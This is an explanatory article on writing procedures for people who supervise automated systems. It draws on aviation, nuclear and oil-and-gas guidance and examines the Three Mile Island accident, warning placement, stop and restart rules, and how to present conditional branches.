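# How to write procedures for people who supervise automated systems

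## What a procedure for supervising an automated system contains

A procedure is a written sequence of steps that a person follows to operate, check or stop a system. Many systems that need procedures run mostly by themselves, such as a reactor whose safety equipment starts its own pumps, an airliner on autopilot, a drug pump on a hospital ward, or an AI agent (software that carries out long tasks with little human input). A supervisor is the person who watches such a system and may intervene, whatever their job title. Most guidance on writing for supervisors comes from nuclear plants, cockpits and oil and gas sites, where trained crews work with equipment they know. This guidance is less certain to apply when one person checks the work of unfamiliar software.

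### What the supervisor does

Engineers call this work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divided it into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. A procedure for handling trouble mostly supports monitoring, diagnosing and intervening. The supervisor notices something, works out what it means, decides whether to intervene, does so if necessary, and at some point hands control back to the machine.

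Working out the state of the system is easy to underrate. A supervisor who has not been controlling the system must first find out where it is heading. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes the machine as a "talented assistant" and says the supervisor has to estimate the system's state before deciding whether the assistant needs help.

Sherry and Bashatah's *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* distinguishes two ways control can pass to the supervisor. The supervisor may see the machine doing something inappropriate and take over, as a driver might when a self-driving car fails to merge and heads for the car alongside. Or the machine may reach its limits and hand over control, as the autopilot of Air France flight 447 did when frozen sensors gave it conflicting airspeeds. The machine normally signals a handover,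 but there may be no signal when a person ought to take over, so the procedure has to describe when to do so.

A supervisor also needs enough time to carry out the procedure. Sherry and Bashatah add up the time a person needs to detect the problem, the time to react and the time the machine needs to respond (brakes do not stop a car at once), and compare the total with the time left before the hazard arrives. They would accept a procedure only if it finishes too late in fewer than one run in a thousand. Among ten rear-end crashes in their analysis of automated vehicles, harder braking would have prevented three. The other seven required a deceleration above 0.7 g, and they judged intervention impossible in those cases. Ten crashes are not many, but the same comparison applies to any automated system, because a supervisor who needs five seconds and has two will be too late however well the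 procedure is written. They also trace the three-second reaction time in American aircraft certification guidance to a 1968 circular, from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. People who supervise more reliable machines probably take longer to notice that something is wrong.

### Why write it down

A pilot who prepares an aircraft for takeoff several times a day can do most of it from memory. In an emergency such as an engine fire, *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a NASA guide for airlines (Barshi, Mauro and colleagues, 2016), recommends that crews read each action instead of relying on memory. The guide's reasons are that crews face emergencies very rarely, usually only in training, and that mistakes in them can be grave. Stress is a further reason, since people under pressure recall less and skip more.

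Written procedures also make people act alike. Barshi and colleagues note that when two airlines merge, pilots from each bring their own informal habits, and a mixed crew may fail to coordinate until the company writes down who does what. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Good practices with respect to the development and use of nuclear power* (1998), procedures form the interface between equipment and staff and are one of the main ways plant managers communicate the standards they expect.

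Not every task needs a written procedure. In the oil and gas industry, HPOG's *Best Practice in Procedure Formatting* (2021) sorts tasks by criticality, familiarity and complexity, and assigns each a full step-by-step procedure, a simpler job aid such as a diagram, or no written instruction. Intervening in an automated system is usually rare and often critical, so it tends to need a step-by-step procedure. But Barshi and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore procedures when they are given unnecessary ones.

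No document can supply knowledge of a situation that its writers did not foresee. Barshi and colleagues say this explicitly, and want general policies to guide the crew where no procedure exists. HPOG describes a more awkward case, in which an operator finds smoke and excessive vibration at a critical control panel. The plant may have a sound procedure for each problem, but the two may contradict each other when both apply. The operator will have to adapt, and may take the blame either for departing from the procedures or for following them.

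### The parts in order

Barshi and colleagues require every procedure to state five things: its purpose, when to use it, who does each step, how to do it, and how to confirm that it worked. These apply to any task, but a procedure for supervising a machine that keeps acting on its own needs more specific parts, all of which appear in a household example.

| Part | In a procedure for a leaking washing machine |
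|---|---|
| Entry condition | Water is on the floor in front of the machine. |
| Expected automatic action | The machine closes its inlet valve. Check that the drum has stopped filling. |
| First action | Close the tap on the wall. |
| Later step | Put a tray under the filter. |
| Warning | Water behind the filter can scald. |
| Note | The door stays locked for two minutes after the drum stops. |
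| Cross-reference | Clean the filter as shown on page 12, then return to step 5. |
| Stop condition | If water reaches the wall socket, stop work and switch off the power at the fuse box. |
| Restart condition | Run the machine again only after you have found the leak and sealed it. |

The **entry condition** is the observation that should prompt a supervisor to start this procedure rather than another. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, defines an off-normal procedure as one that begins when an operator observes something or an alarm sounds, and that is meant to correct the condition before it requires an emergency procedure. Barshi and colleagues advise naming such procedures after what the crew will perceive ("Smoke in the cockpit") rather than the system that may be at fault, because the crew will notice the smoke before it knows the cause. Writers often forget to include the entry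 condition. When Sherry and Bashatah used the AI model Claude to turn a user manual into steps, the steps included an instruction to "take over immediately" but not the circumstances in which the operator should do so.

**Expected automatic actions** are what the machine should already have done by itself. Before taking any action of their own, supervisors check both that the machine gave each command and that the command took effect. Barshi and colleagues make the same point about wing flaps. A pilot who answers "set" tells a colleague very little, while "position fifteen, indicated fifteen" reports both where the lever is and where the flaps went. In the laundry room, a lit "valve closed" symbol shows only the command, so the supervisor also checks that the drum has stopped filling.

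The **first actions** limit the harm and come before any search for the cause. Some are so urgent that the crew must do them before anyone finds the right page, despite the rule against relying on memory. Barshi and colleagues recommend avoiding these memory items whenever possible and clearly marking any that remain.

In **later steps**, the supervisor finds the cause and either repairs it or brings the system to a safe state, where it does no further harm. Both guides call for short commands with a verb in each, and HPOG calls for one action per step. For steps that apply only under a certain condition, HPOG reserves "if" for something that may or may not happen, so that the supervisor moves on when it has not, and "when" for something expected, so that the supervisor waits. If the writer swaps them, the supervisor may wait for an event that never comes or move on just before one that does.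 A continuous step stays in force while the supervisor carries out later ones ("keep checking the floor for water"). For continuous or repeated actions, Barshi and colleagues ask the writer to state what to repeat, when to stop, and whether the supervisor may continue with the rest of the procedure in the meantime.

A **warning** is a statement of danger written in the procedure. Usage varies between industries. Some writers treat "warning" and "caution" as synonyms, while others use "warning" for danger to people and "caution" for danger to equipment. HPOG grades its messages from "danger" down to "caution". Barshi and colleagues limit each warning to a single hazard, its consequences and any critical time limit, and place it before the step it concerns, on the same page. So the warning about scalding water belongs above the step that opens the filter, although the table lists it later.

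Both guides also forbid actions inside warnings. HPOG explains that experienced workers expect actions in the numbered steps and advice in the boxes, so they may skip an action that sits in a box. The rule is hard to follow. HPOG's own model of a good electrical warning says that the main disconnect must be off and locked before servicing, which is effectively an instruction. A writer can keep the hazard in the box and put the action in its own numbered step.

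A **note** gives information that helps with a step but doesn't describe a danger. HPOG advises that it may go before or after the step, depending on when the worker needs it. A note should not contain actions.

A **cross-reference** sends the reader to another place in the documents. HPOG distinguishes "referencing", after which the reader comes back, from "branching", after which the reader does not. A reader who confuses the two can skip half a procedure or do half of it twice. The usual phrases don't make the difference clear, since HPOG lists "per" among the suitable words for both. Barshi and colleagues prefer to put every necessary step in the procedure itself. Where that is impractical, they want the reader to be told explicitly either to return to the original procedure or not to continue it. Any change to a procedure can also leave a reference elsewhere pointing to the wrong step,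 and the IAEA estimates that a nuclear plant with 4,000 to 6,000 procedures may process 200 to 300 changes a month.

The **stop condition** is the observation on which the supervisor must halt the system or an action in progress. Two people must be able to judge it the same way, so HPOG's advice on numbers is especially important here. The procedure should say "if tank level rises above 26.5 feet" rather than "if tank level gets too high", which people could argue about when they need to act. The writer must also specify the safe state, because stopping is not always safe. Switching off a washing machine and shutting the tap ends the problem, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands.

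The **restart condition** is what must be true before the stopped system may run again. Neither the five requirements of Barshi and colleagues nor HPOG's list of recommended components includes a separate entry for the restart condition or the stop condition. HPOG comes closest with "final conditions", a description of how to leave the equipment. The omission is understandable in guides for people who mostly do the work themselves and can just stop working. But an automated system will keep running until someone stops it, and may start again before anyone has found out what went wrong.

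### Procedures and checklists

Cockpits use two kinds of list that are both called "checklists". Barshi and colleagues call a list of actions a "do-list" when the reader looks at an item, performs it and moves on to the next. A do-list must contain every action. A checklist in the narrower sense is for confirming work that someone has already done. In normal operations, a pilot configures the aircraft from memory, and the crew then reads a short list to verify the result.

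A checklist that only confirms completed work can leave out most of the steps. Barshi and colleagues would include critical items, whose omission directly endangers the flight, and representative items, each of which stands for a group of actions. For instance, if all the engine indications are normal, the crew must have completed the starting sequence correctly. A supervisor who has not done the work and follows such a checklist as instructions will miss every action the writer left to memory. From here on, "procedure" includes any list that a person reads and then does, even if it is titled "checklist", and "checklist" alone means a list that confirms completed work.

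### Warnings and alerts

A warning is written in the procedure, while an alert is a signal that the machine gives as it runs, such as a light, a sound or a message. People often call both "warnings", but they can be wrong for different reasons. The writer composes a warning in advance, with time to think but without seeing the actual event. An alert responds to the event but depends on sensors and on what its designers expected. The machine can also fail to give an alert, so silence does not prove that nothing is wrong. Barshi and colleagues recall that the horn meant to tell pilots that they have not set the aircraft for takeoff has failed in the past, on Northwest flight 255 and Spanair flight 5022.

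A warning or an alert can conflict with another warning or alert. One sample warning in the NASA guide tells the crew not to attempt a manual restart if the automatic start fails, because the starter may be damaged. If the engine display then shows a message calling for a manual restart, the crew has two official instructions and neither indicates which prevails. HPOG's operator who observes both smoke and vibration is in a similar position, except that the observations are compatible and the procedures they lead to are not. A writer can settle some of these conflicts beforehand by ranking the instructions, but others will be found only when someone tries the procedure.

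### Five design questions

A procedure can be correct in every line and still fail its reader. The IAEA accordingly separates verification, which establishes that a procedure is technically and administratively correct, from validation, which establishes that people can use it and that it works as intended. Barshi and colleagues have pilots who took no part in the writing try the procedure in a simulator. In one case that they evaluated, pilots' observed errors fell by 84 per cent with procedures developed by their process. The developers of the method report that figure themselves, and it credits the whole process, so it cannot tell a writer which rule of layout earned its place. Five choices remain open for anyone who sits down to write:

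- **Warnings.** How many should there be, and does repeating one help? Barshi and colleagues hold that overuse weakens them all.
- **Cross-references.** Should the writer copy the needed steps into the procedure, which creates duplicates to keep up to date, or point to them, which risks losing the reader on the way?
- **Branches.** A branch tells the reader to continue at another step or in another procedure without returning. With several such choices in a row, does prose, a table or a flowchart lead to fewer wrong turns?
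- **Step order.** Should steps follow the sequence of the work, which is easier to learn, or put the most important first, in case an interruption cuts the list short?
- **Stopping.** Which observation obliges the supervisor to halt the machine or an action in progress, and what permits a restart? Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant cut back emergency cooling that their reactor needed in 1979, and the question has returned with laws that require human oversight of some AI systems.

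## Three Mile Island, contradictory instructions and the rule for stopping, 1979–1982

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the emergency pumps started automatically and sent water into a reactor that was losing it. The operators reduced the flow for a reason they had learned in training, which would have been a good one on almost any other day. Much of the American nuclear industry's advice on warnings, stop rules and conflicting instructions dates from the three years after the accident.

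### How the operators came to cut back the cooling

A reactor of this type heats water that high pressure keeps liquid. A tall tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, is connected to the water loop. When the water in the loop warms and expands, it compresses the steam instead of straining the pipes. If the tank fills completely with water, this steam cushion disappears, and a small change in temperature can cause a violent change in pressure. Operators call this "going solid" and learn to avoid it by keeping the pressurizer's water level within a set range. In normal operation, the gauge that shows this level is also a fair guide to how much water the whole loop contains. The plant had no gauge for the water level over the reactor core.

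On 28 March 1979 the trouble began elsewhere, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the coolant warmed, its pressure rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to let some of it out. The reactor shut itself down, as its designers intended. The rest took a few minutes:

1. The pressure came back down, and the relief valve should have closed. It stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped. The operators assumed that the valve had shut.
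2. Because of a blockage in the emergency water lines, no backup water reached the steam generators, and they boiled dry about a minute and 45 seconds into the accident.
3. The coolant heated up again and expanded, which pushed the pressurizer level up further.
4. At about two minutes, with the level still rising, the pressure in the loop dropped sharply. Two high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system, started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute.
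5. The level went on rising. The operators took this to mean that the system had plenty of water.
6. They cut the injection flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The President's Commission on the accident, which reported in October 1979, found that the operators "were conditioned to maintain the specified water level" and that they were worried the plant was going solid. For long periods that day the injection pumps were off or delivering too little water, and much of the core was uncovered. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

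The readings were confusing because the high water level suggested too much water, while the falling pressure suggested a leak. A leak at the top of the pressurizer can cause both. Water surges up towards the opening, and as the pressure falls, some of the water elsewhere in the loop boils and the steam pushes more water into the pressurizer. The gauge could therefore read full while the core was running out of water.

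The crew therefore had two conflicting instructions. The automatic system's instruction was to keep injecting water because the pressure was low. Their training and the rules for running the pressurizer told them to hold the level and not let the tank fill. Overfilling the pressurizer can damage valves and pipes, but uncovering the core is far more dangerous because the core can melt. The operators needed to know that the instruction to keep injecting took priority.

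The operators were unlikely to find that out from their procedures. Ostrom, Hill and colleagues' case study from a government laboratory in Idaho, *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, lists the faults that the NRC's investigators found in the procedures of the time. It was not always clear which procedure applied to which situation. The instructions seldom described how the plant should respond if an action had worked, and they relied too much on short-term memory. They also gave operators poor help with diagnosis. Yet each procedure covered a specific event, so a crew that had not diagnosed the event had no way to pick the right one.

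The Commission found that the plant's managers and engineers, like the operators, had difficulty analysing what was happening. It also found that the NRC had concentrated on large leaks and paid much less attention to small ones like this.

The Commission's finding about the pumps is strong, but it is mainly about the physics of cooling the reactor. It doesn't show that a clearer procedure would have kept the operators from changing the flow. They had not recognised that they were losing coolant, so they might never have opened the procedure for it. The wording of procedures and the way operators choose among them therefore need separate repairs.

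### What a review of nine plants found

The NRC hired a California contractor to work on the wording. *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay, 1981) describes a review of emergency procedures from nine nuclear plants, with most attention to small coolant leaks. The reviewers assessed each set against a checklist, visited several of the plants and their simulators, and included some faults they noticed along the way. They then tabulated every fault they counted as a problem in at least 40 per cent of cases.

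| Fault | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Commands inside cautions and notes | 100% |
| Cautions not directly before the step they concern | 100% |
| Actions not grouped under task headings | 100% |
| Missing or incomplete provision for a second person to verify the work | 90% |
| Names of controls and gauges differ from the labels on the panel | 83% |
| Decisions with several variables poorly presented | 78% |
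| Final page not clearly marked | 65% |
| Actions not broken down into steps | 56% |
| Unnecessary explanation included | 50% |
| Worksheets missing or inadequate | 50% |
| Specific control positions and gauge values missing | 44% |

The precise figures are somewhat doubtful. Fuchs and colleagues present them as proportions of nine plants, but no number of plants out of nine comes to 50, 65, 83 or 90 per cent. The 83 per cent is five of the six plants they visited. They don't explain the 50, 65 or 90 per cent, and elsewhere they write of shares of procedures instead of plants. The figures of 100 per cent are easier to interpret. They presumably mean that the fault turned up at every plant, not that every warning had it.

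The examples say more than the percentages about how the faults could hurt. In one procedure, a note explained that if the motors of the reactor coolant pumps were drawing less than 600 amps, or if the current was falling, the core was approaching inadequate cooling. The same note called on the operator to "take action" to remove more heat and add coolant if required. This is about as important as an instruction in a nuclear plant gets. But it sat in a note, and it didn't specify the action. The suggested rewrite turns it into numbered steps that name the ammeter to read and the pumps to start. (It also has the operator watch the ammeter for five minutes before starting them, a delay that was not in the original, so rewriting for clarity can change what the crew does.)

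Another procedure contained the step "Maintain adequate pressurizer pressure." The rewrite names the two controllers, the setting for each and a target pressure.

Fuchs and colleagues wanted a second person to check decisions as well as actions. Since a decision can't be seen the way a closed valve can, they suggest asking the operator to explain the reason aloud before acting on it. At Three Mile Island, "I'm cutting the injection because the pressurizer is nearly full" might have prompted somebody to ask about the pressure. It might not have worked, though, because a second person helps most when watching something different, and the whole crew had learned to fear a full pressurizer.

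The table is good evidence that these faults were common in written procedures, but weak evidence of how much harm each one did. Fuchs and colleagues argue that the faults "could invite" errors, but they did not give operators good and bad versions and count the mistakes. Their principles came largely from an Air Force study of maintenance work, in which a researcher named Inaba found that better-designed procedures could bring errors close to zero. Aircraft maintenance is calmer than a reactor emergency, so that result may not apply to one. When Ostrom and colleagues searched the literature about a decade later, they found that most advice on writing procedures was still "good practice" that nobody had proved by experiment.

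### A stop rule inside a warning

The reviewers' example of a badly presented decision comes from a procedure for a reactor with injection pumps similar to those at Three Mile Island, where cutting back the injection ruined the core. In the numbered step, the operator controls the pressure by partly closing the pumps' discharge valves and, if required, using an auxiliary spray. The step then sets a range of 28 to 57 per cent for the pressurizer level.

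Underneath, in a paragraph headed "CAUTION", comes a prohibition. If the automatic safety signal has started the injection, the operator must not reduce or stop the flow unless three things are true:

- The operator can keep the coolant at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. Engineers call this margin subcooling.
- The temperature in the cold leg, the pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor, is steady or falling.
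- The pressurizer level is between 28 and 57 per cent.

The logic is simple enough to write on one line. Let S mean that the safety signal has occurred, and let A, B and C be the three conditions. The operator may reduce the flow only if

not S, or (A and B and C).

This rule is a considerably better safeguard than what the crew at Three Mile Island had in mind. Under it, operators keep the pumps running if the coolant is about to boil, which fails the subcooling test, or if the pressurizer is filling up, which fails the level test. The crew had cut the flow because the pressurizer was full, which the rule treats as a reason not to cut it.

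But the rule comes after the step it restricts, so an operator who carries out each instruction on reading it will throttle the valves before seeing the prohibition. The old conflict also remains. Suppose the level is at 80 per cent. Under the numbered step, the operator should bring it down to 57, and the obvious way is to inject less water, but the warning prohibits that until the level is already below 57. Presumably the warning takes precedence, but the operator would have to guess that in an emergency.

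Fuchs and colleagues rewrote the passage as five numbered steps:

1. Set the temperature controllers for 50°F of subcooling and watch them for one minute. If the margin cannot be maintained, go to step 6. Otherwise continue.
2. Check the cold-leg temperature. If it is rising, go to step 6. Otherwise continue.
3. Check the pressurizer level. If it is outside 28 to 57 per cent, go to step 6. Otherwise continue.
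4. Adjust the injection valves to hold the pressure within a stated range. If that works, go to step 6. Otherwise continue.
5. Open four valves to start the auxiliary spray.

In the rewritten procedure, each test has its own number and names its own instruments, and the tests now come before the valve steps. When a test fails, the operator skips the step that would have reduced the flow. Fuchs and colleagues consider the main feature of the rewrite to be that it directs readers past steps that do not apply to them.

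The trouble is step 6, which they do not print. Every route ends there.

| How the operator reached step 6 | Injection flow on arrival |
|---|---|
| Subcooling could not be maintained | Not reduced |
| Cold-leg temperature was rising | Not reduced |
| Pressurizer level was out of range | Not reduced |
| All tests passed and the valves held the pressure | Adjusted, probably reduced |
| All tests passed but the pressure needed the spray as well | Adjusted, probably reduced, with the spray on |

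An operator can reach step 6 either after failing a test, when the reactor may be in danger and needs all the water it can get, or after passing every test, when the reactor is recovering. The instruction is the same in both cases, and nothing on the page shows which one applies. An operator who has just taken over from a colleague, or who has lost count during an interruption, can't tell whether anyone has reduced the flow.

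The rewrite also dropped the original's explicit prohibition. An operator who fails a test skips the throttling step, but no instruction tells them not to throttle later. The original conditions had to remain true, but the new version has the operator check them only once, before step 4. If the coolant then warms towards boiling with the flow already reduced, no step restores the flow.

Fuchs and colleagues offered the rewrite only as an illustration. They state that their remedies are not meant to be technically accurate, and that they invented instrument names and values where they lacked the data. So it would be unfair to object to the pressures in it, but readers can fairly criticize the order of the tests and where the branches lead, because the example was supposed to illustrate them.

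A version with the same three tests could separate the outcomes. Like theirs, the following shows only a structure and is no guide to running a reactor:

1. Leave the injection at full flow.
2. Check subcooling, cold-leg temperature and pressurizer level. If any test fails, stay at full flow and repeat this step.
3. If all three pass, reduce the flow in the stated amount.
4. While the flow is reduced, keep checking all three. If any test fails, restore full flow and return to step 2.

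Here the step number indicates the state of the pumps. Flow is full at step 2 and reduced at step 4. Step 4 is continuous, so operators may reduce the flow only while the conditions hold.

Good layout still can't fix the upper limit of 57 per cent. With the level at 80 per cent and the pumps at full flow, the level will probably keep rising, and the operator will repeat step 2 indefinitely. An engineer has to decide whether the procedure should forbid reducing the flow at a high level when the coolant is well below boiling, or whether the test needs only a lower limit. The conflict is obvious when the step is written as a loop, but it was easy to miss when the limit was in a paragraph of small conditions under a step.

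### What belongs in a warning

Fuchs and colleagues drew two rules from examples such as these, and later guides have kept both. A warning should contain no commands, and it should come directly before the step it applies to. They argue that an operator is likely to read a warning placed anywhere else too early or too late. The NRC's *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures*, which followed in 1982, added that an operator should be able to read a warning from beginning to end without interruption, so it should not be split by a step or a page break.

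In the Idaho case study, a toy procedure for changing a light bulb shows all three rules. Step 1 is to check that the lamp is unplugged. A one-line warning that the bulb may break if handled roughly appears next, directly above step 2, "Remove old bulb." The warning describes a danger but includes no action, so a reader who skipped it would still perform every step in the right order, though perhaps with less care.

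A writer can therefore check whether warnings and notes contain actions by covering them and carrying out the remaining steps. If a valve ends up in the wrong position, one of them contained an action. If the only added danger comes from the reader being less careful, the warnings are being used properly.

The stop rule fails this test badly. "Do not reduce the flow unless…" governs a decision based on three measurements, so under the 1981 rules it has to go into the steps. It resembles a warning because it is negative, concerns danger and can be obeyed without moving anything. The warning itself should state only the hazard, which is that reducing the flow while the coolant is near boiling can uncover the core. Fuchs and colleagues did not always separate the two themselves. When they repaired a procedure for a low-water alarm, they left a "go to" instruction inside a caution.

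Explanations are more open to disagreement. Fuchs and colleagues would move them into training, arguing that an emergency is too late to learn how a system works. They cite a long paragraph about how coolant temperatures behave when cooling fails, and replace it with a small table in which the operator looks up two temperatures and finds the next step. The table is surely better for someone in a hurry. But the operators at Three Mile Island had learned in training to trust the pressurizer level.

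A narrower rule in the same guidelines would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. Fuchs and colleagues recommend notes and warnings for operators who are about to use a control or indicator that doesn't behave as they might expect. The light for the relief valve was such an indicator. "This light shows the signal to the valve, not the position of the valve" is an explanation, but it takes only one line and belongs beside the step in which the operator reads the light.

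### Choosing by cause or by function

Better warnings help only an operator who has the right procedure open. In 1979, plants had event-based procedures, one for each accident their designers had analysed, so the operator had to work out which accident was happening before choosing one. After Three Mile Island, the NRC promoted function-based procedures instead. These start from what the plant needs to stay safe, such as a way to carry heat out of the core, and give the steps for restoring it, whatever the cause.

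The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) distinguishes procedures organised by single symptoms, by safety functions and by the overall state of the plant. A symptom is one measurement outside its limits, a function combines the measurements relevant to the same need, and a state combines all the measurements. The IAEA considers the three kinds of procedure very similar. In each, operators act on what they can measure now and do not have to reconstruct how the plant got there.

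Event-based procedures let a crew that knows the cause take the best action for it, whereas a general procedure can often offer only a safe one. If a tube in one of four steam generators is leaking, for example, the crew needs to find out which one and isolate it, and a general procedure for keeping the core cool would not include those steps. The IAEA holds that, after a common first procedure, event-based procedures ensure the best recovery in most cases, provided that the designers foresaw that kind of event and no important safety system has failed.

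To prepare for unforeseen events, Fuchs and colleagues proposed that analysts should examine the system exhaustively and write a course of action for each new situation, so that the crew would have to improvise less and less. They admitted that this analysis is slow and that, until it is complete, operators must fall back on their own knowledge of the plant.

A list of procedures for individual faults will never cover every emergency. Real emergencies, as the IAEA describes them, combine a fault with whatever the plant was doing at the time and with unexpected responses from the equipment and the operators. Twenty possible faults require 20 procedures if they occur one at a time, but they form 190 pairs, even before counting a pump that fails to start or a valve left closed. The accident at Three Mile Island combined a loss of feedwater, a blocked backup supply, a stuck valve and a misleading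 light. Far fewer kinds of action are required than there are combinations of events that can make them necessary, and the IAEA argues on this basis that the list of plant states, sorted by the action each requires, is finite.

The other half of the reply is that crews can misdiagnose the event, and I think this is hard to answer in defense of event-based procedures. A crew that picks the wrong event will correctly follow the wrong procedure, and may interpret each new measurement in light of its first diagnosis. A function-based check doesn't require a diagnosis, and operators repeat it at intervals, so they can discover a mistake made two minutes into an event when they check again at ten minutes.

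The drawback is that the action may be second best. The IAEA says that steps to restore a safety function "need not be an optimum response", as long as they protect the plant until the crew has diagnosed the event well enough to do better. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a reactor, where the difference between a good response and the best one usually matters much less than whether the core melts. It would be less clearly reasonable where the general safe action itself does serious harm.

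Most plants did not have to choose between the two kinds of procedure. The IAEA favours using both, but notes that they can contradict each other. If a critical safety function needs restoring, it therefore gives the procedure for that function priority over all others. An operator halfway through an event-based procedure leaves it, restores the function, and then returns to the event.

Functions can also conflict with one another, so they need an order of priority. Crews at reactors designed by Westinghouse, for example, check six in a fixed sequence: keeping the chain reaction shut down, cooling the core, having somewhere to send the heat, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building and holding the right amount of water in the loop. The crew deals with the most severe threat first and uses the sequence to choose between threats of equal severity. A pressurizer that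 is too full comes under the last function.

That ranking resolves the contradiction in the events of 28 March. The high level is a problem with the amount of water in the loop. The pressure has fallen until the coolant is close to boiling, which is a problem with cooling the core. Core cooling ranks higher, so the pumps stay on. The operators don't have to know about the stuck valve or decide whether the gauge is misleading them. They may still worry, with good reason, about going solid, but they have official guidance on which worry comes first.

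A crew busy with an event-based procedure is badly placed to notice that a function is under threat. In one country that the IAEA describes, the control room operators follow the event-based procedure while a separate shift technical advisor watches the overall state of the plant. When the measurements reach set limits, the advisor orders the operators to leave their procedure and use the state-based one. The advisor is a stronger version of the second person whom Fuchs and colleagues wanted, with different information to look at, a different question in mind and the authority to interrupt.

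The first minutes need their own procedure because no one has yet diagnosed anything. The IAEA wants a single entry procedure that a crew can use, without detailed knowledge of the cause, to check that the automatic systems have responded properly and correct any that have not. It also asks for a clear order of priority among the signals for starting a procedure, in case several appear at once. At the test reactor in Idaho, which adopted this arrangement, operators always begin with the same procedure, in which they limit the damage, stabilise the plant and read the main safety measurements. They then go to a procedure for restoring a function or, if they can identify the event, to one for recovering from it.

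Ranking by function depends on two things that nuclear plants have and other systems may lack. The first is agreement on a short list of functions, in an order that holds in nearly every emergency. A reactor's physics largely determines that list and its order. The order is less clear for a drug pump on a hospital ward, because too much of a drug and too little can both kill, and which is worse depends on the drug and the patient. The second is an instrument for each function. Nobody at Three Mile Island could read the water level over the core, so operators following a procedure that began "check that water covers the core" would have gone back to the pressurizer gauge. The IAEA therefore treats better instruments as part of the same reform.

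In December 1982, according to *Task HF4*, the NRC required every plant to submit a package explaining how it would produce its upgraded emergency procedures. It also recommended that each plant have its own writers' guide, so that procedure writers would treat matters such as the placement of warnings consistently. NRC inspectors later examined the results at 29 plants and still found numerous problems, according to a summary by Ostrom and colleagues. Some plants had written the guide after the procedures it was meant to guide. Some guides were vague about how to set out certain kinds of step, or had been written with little advice from the operators who would use the procedures. Ten years after the accident, some plants had still not tested their procedures.

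## Conditional branches in prose, tables and flowcharts, 1973–1992

Fuchs and colleagues tried to repair the three-condition stop rule, but their rewrite went wrong where the operator had to choose a route. A writer can present such choices in a sentence, a list, a table or a flowchart. Researchers began comparing some of these formats in the late 1960s, and the nuclear industry consulted their results when it rewrote its procedures after Three Mile Island.

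### What the experiments compared

*Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures* (Barnes, Moore and colleagues, 1989) gathered the research for the NRC. It cites five studies, including Wright and Reid (1973), as evidence against giving instructions in ordinary prose. Kammann (1975) reported that readers understood complex prose instructions only two-thirds of the time. Kammann studied telephone dialling instructions, which consist mostly of decisions, and found that a flowchart could produce better comprehension than prose.

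The other experiments had even less to do with reactors. Tuddenham (1968) turned the steps for diagnosing from an X-ray into flowcharts, used them in a classroom and judged them better than other formats. Aspinall (1976) studied nurses, who often diagnosed from a memorised list of symptoms. They remembered only a few, so they could settle on a disease whose other symptoms the patient did not have. Nurses who used decision trees became significantly more accurate. Fleishman and two colleagues (1980) found that a flowchart of 40 yes-or-no questions worked better than a rating scale for assessing the abilities a job requires.

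Barnes and colleagues infer from this that reactor operators "ought to make fewer errors" with flowcharts when a task requires many decisions. The tentative "ought" is appropriate, because the experiments compared flowcharts with prose, a rating scale and, presumably, nurses' memories. Tuddenham's experiment may have included something closer to the numbered lists of conditional steps that nuclear plants already had. The evidence for taking conditions out of paragraphs is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for putting them into flowcharts is much weaker.

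The tasks also differed from a supervisor's in that the situation didn't change while the reader worked through the questions. An X-ray stays the same, but with a reactor, the answer to the first question may have changed by the time the operator reaches the fourth.

In *Flowcharts vs. Program Design Languages*, a 1978 experiment, software designers produced better and more detailed designs in a structured text notation than in flowcharts, where they abbreviated more and used other tricks to save space. This doesn't contradict Kammann's result, because the designers were writing instructions rather than following them. But people who write procedures as flowcharts may also be tempted to leave things out to fit the small boxes.

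Barnes and colleagues found only a few studies of flowcharts used as procedures, since most of the literature concerned diagrams of computer code. They call their own techniques hypotheses that still need testing.

### IF, AND, OR and UNLESS

The condition must be clear in any layout. The NRC's 1982 guidelines, as Barnes and colleagues summarise them, put the condition before the action: "IF the reactor trips, THEN trip the turbine." They reject "Trip the turbine IF the reactor trips". With that wording, an operator who acts on each phrase as a colleague reads it out will trip the turbine before hearing the "if".

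Two other guides supply most of the remaining rules. Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues (1981) wrote *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* for the NRC in the same year as Fuchs and colleagues. The second guide, *Conditional Action Steps*, is for writers of technical procedures in general.

| Word | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| IF | Use it for a condition that may or may not hold. Say next what to do if it does not. | HPOG; Morgenstern and colleagues |
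| WHEN | Use it for a condition that the reader should expect and wait for. | HPOG |
| THEN | Use it to introduce the action, never to run one action into the next. | Morgenstern and colleagues |
| AND | Every condition must hold. With more than four, make a list. | Morgenstern and colleagues |
| OR | At least one condition must hold. Both together also count. | Morgenstern and colleagues |
| NOT | Use it to negate a condition. | *Conditional Action Steps* |
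| UNLESS, EXCEPT, BUT, ONLY | Never use them to present a condition. | *Conditional Action Steps* |

The ban on "unless" prevents an ambiguity. Under the instruction "Do not restart the pump unless the pressure is below 100," the pump stays off at 120. At 80, the operator may restart it, but the sentence does not make clear whether they must. "IF the pressure is below 100, THEN restart the pump" requires a restart, and "IF the pressure is 100 or above, THEN leave the pump off" forbids one. Without "unless", the writer has to decide whether the plant needs the first instruction, the second, or both.

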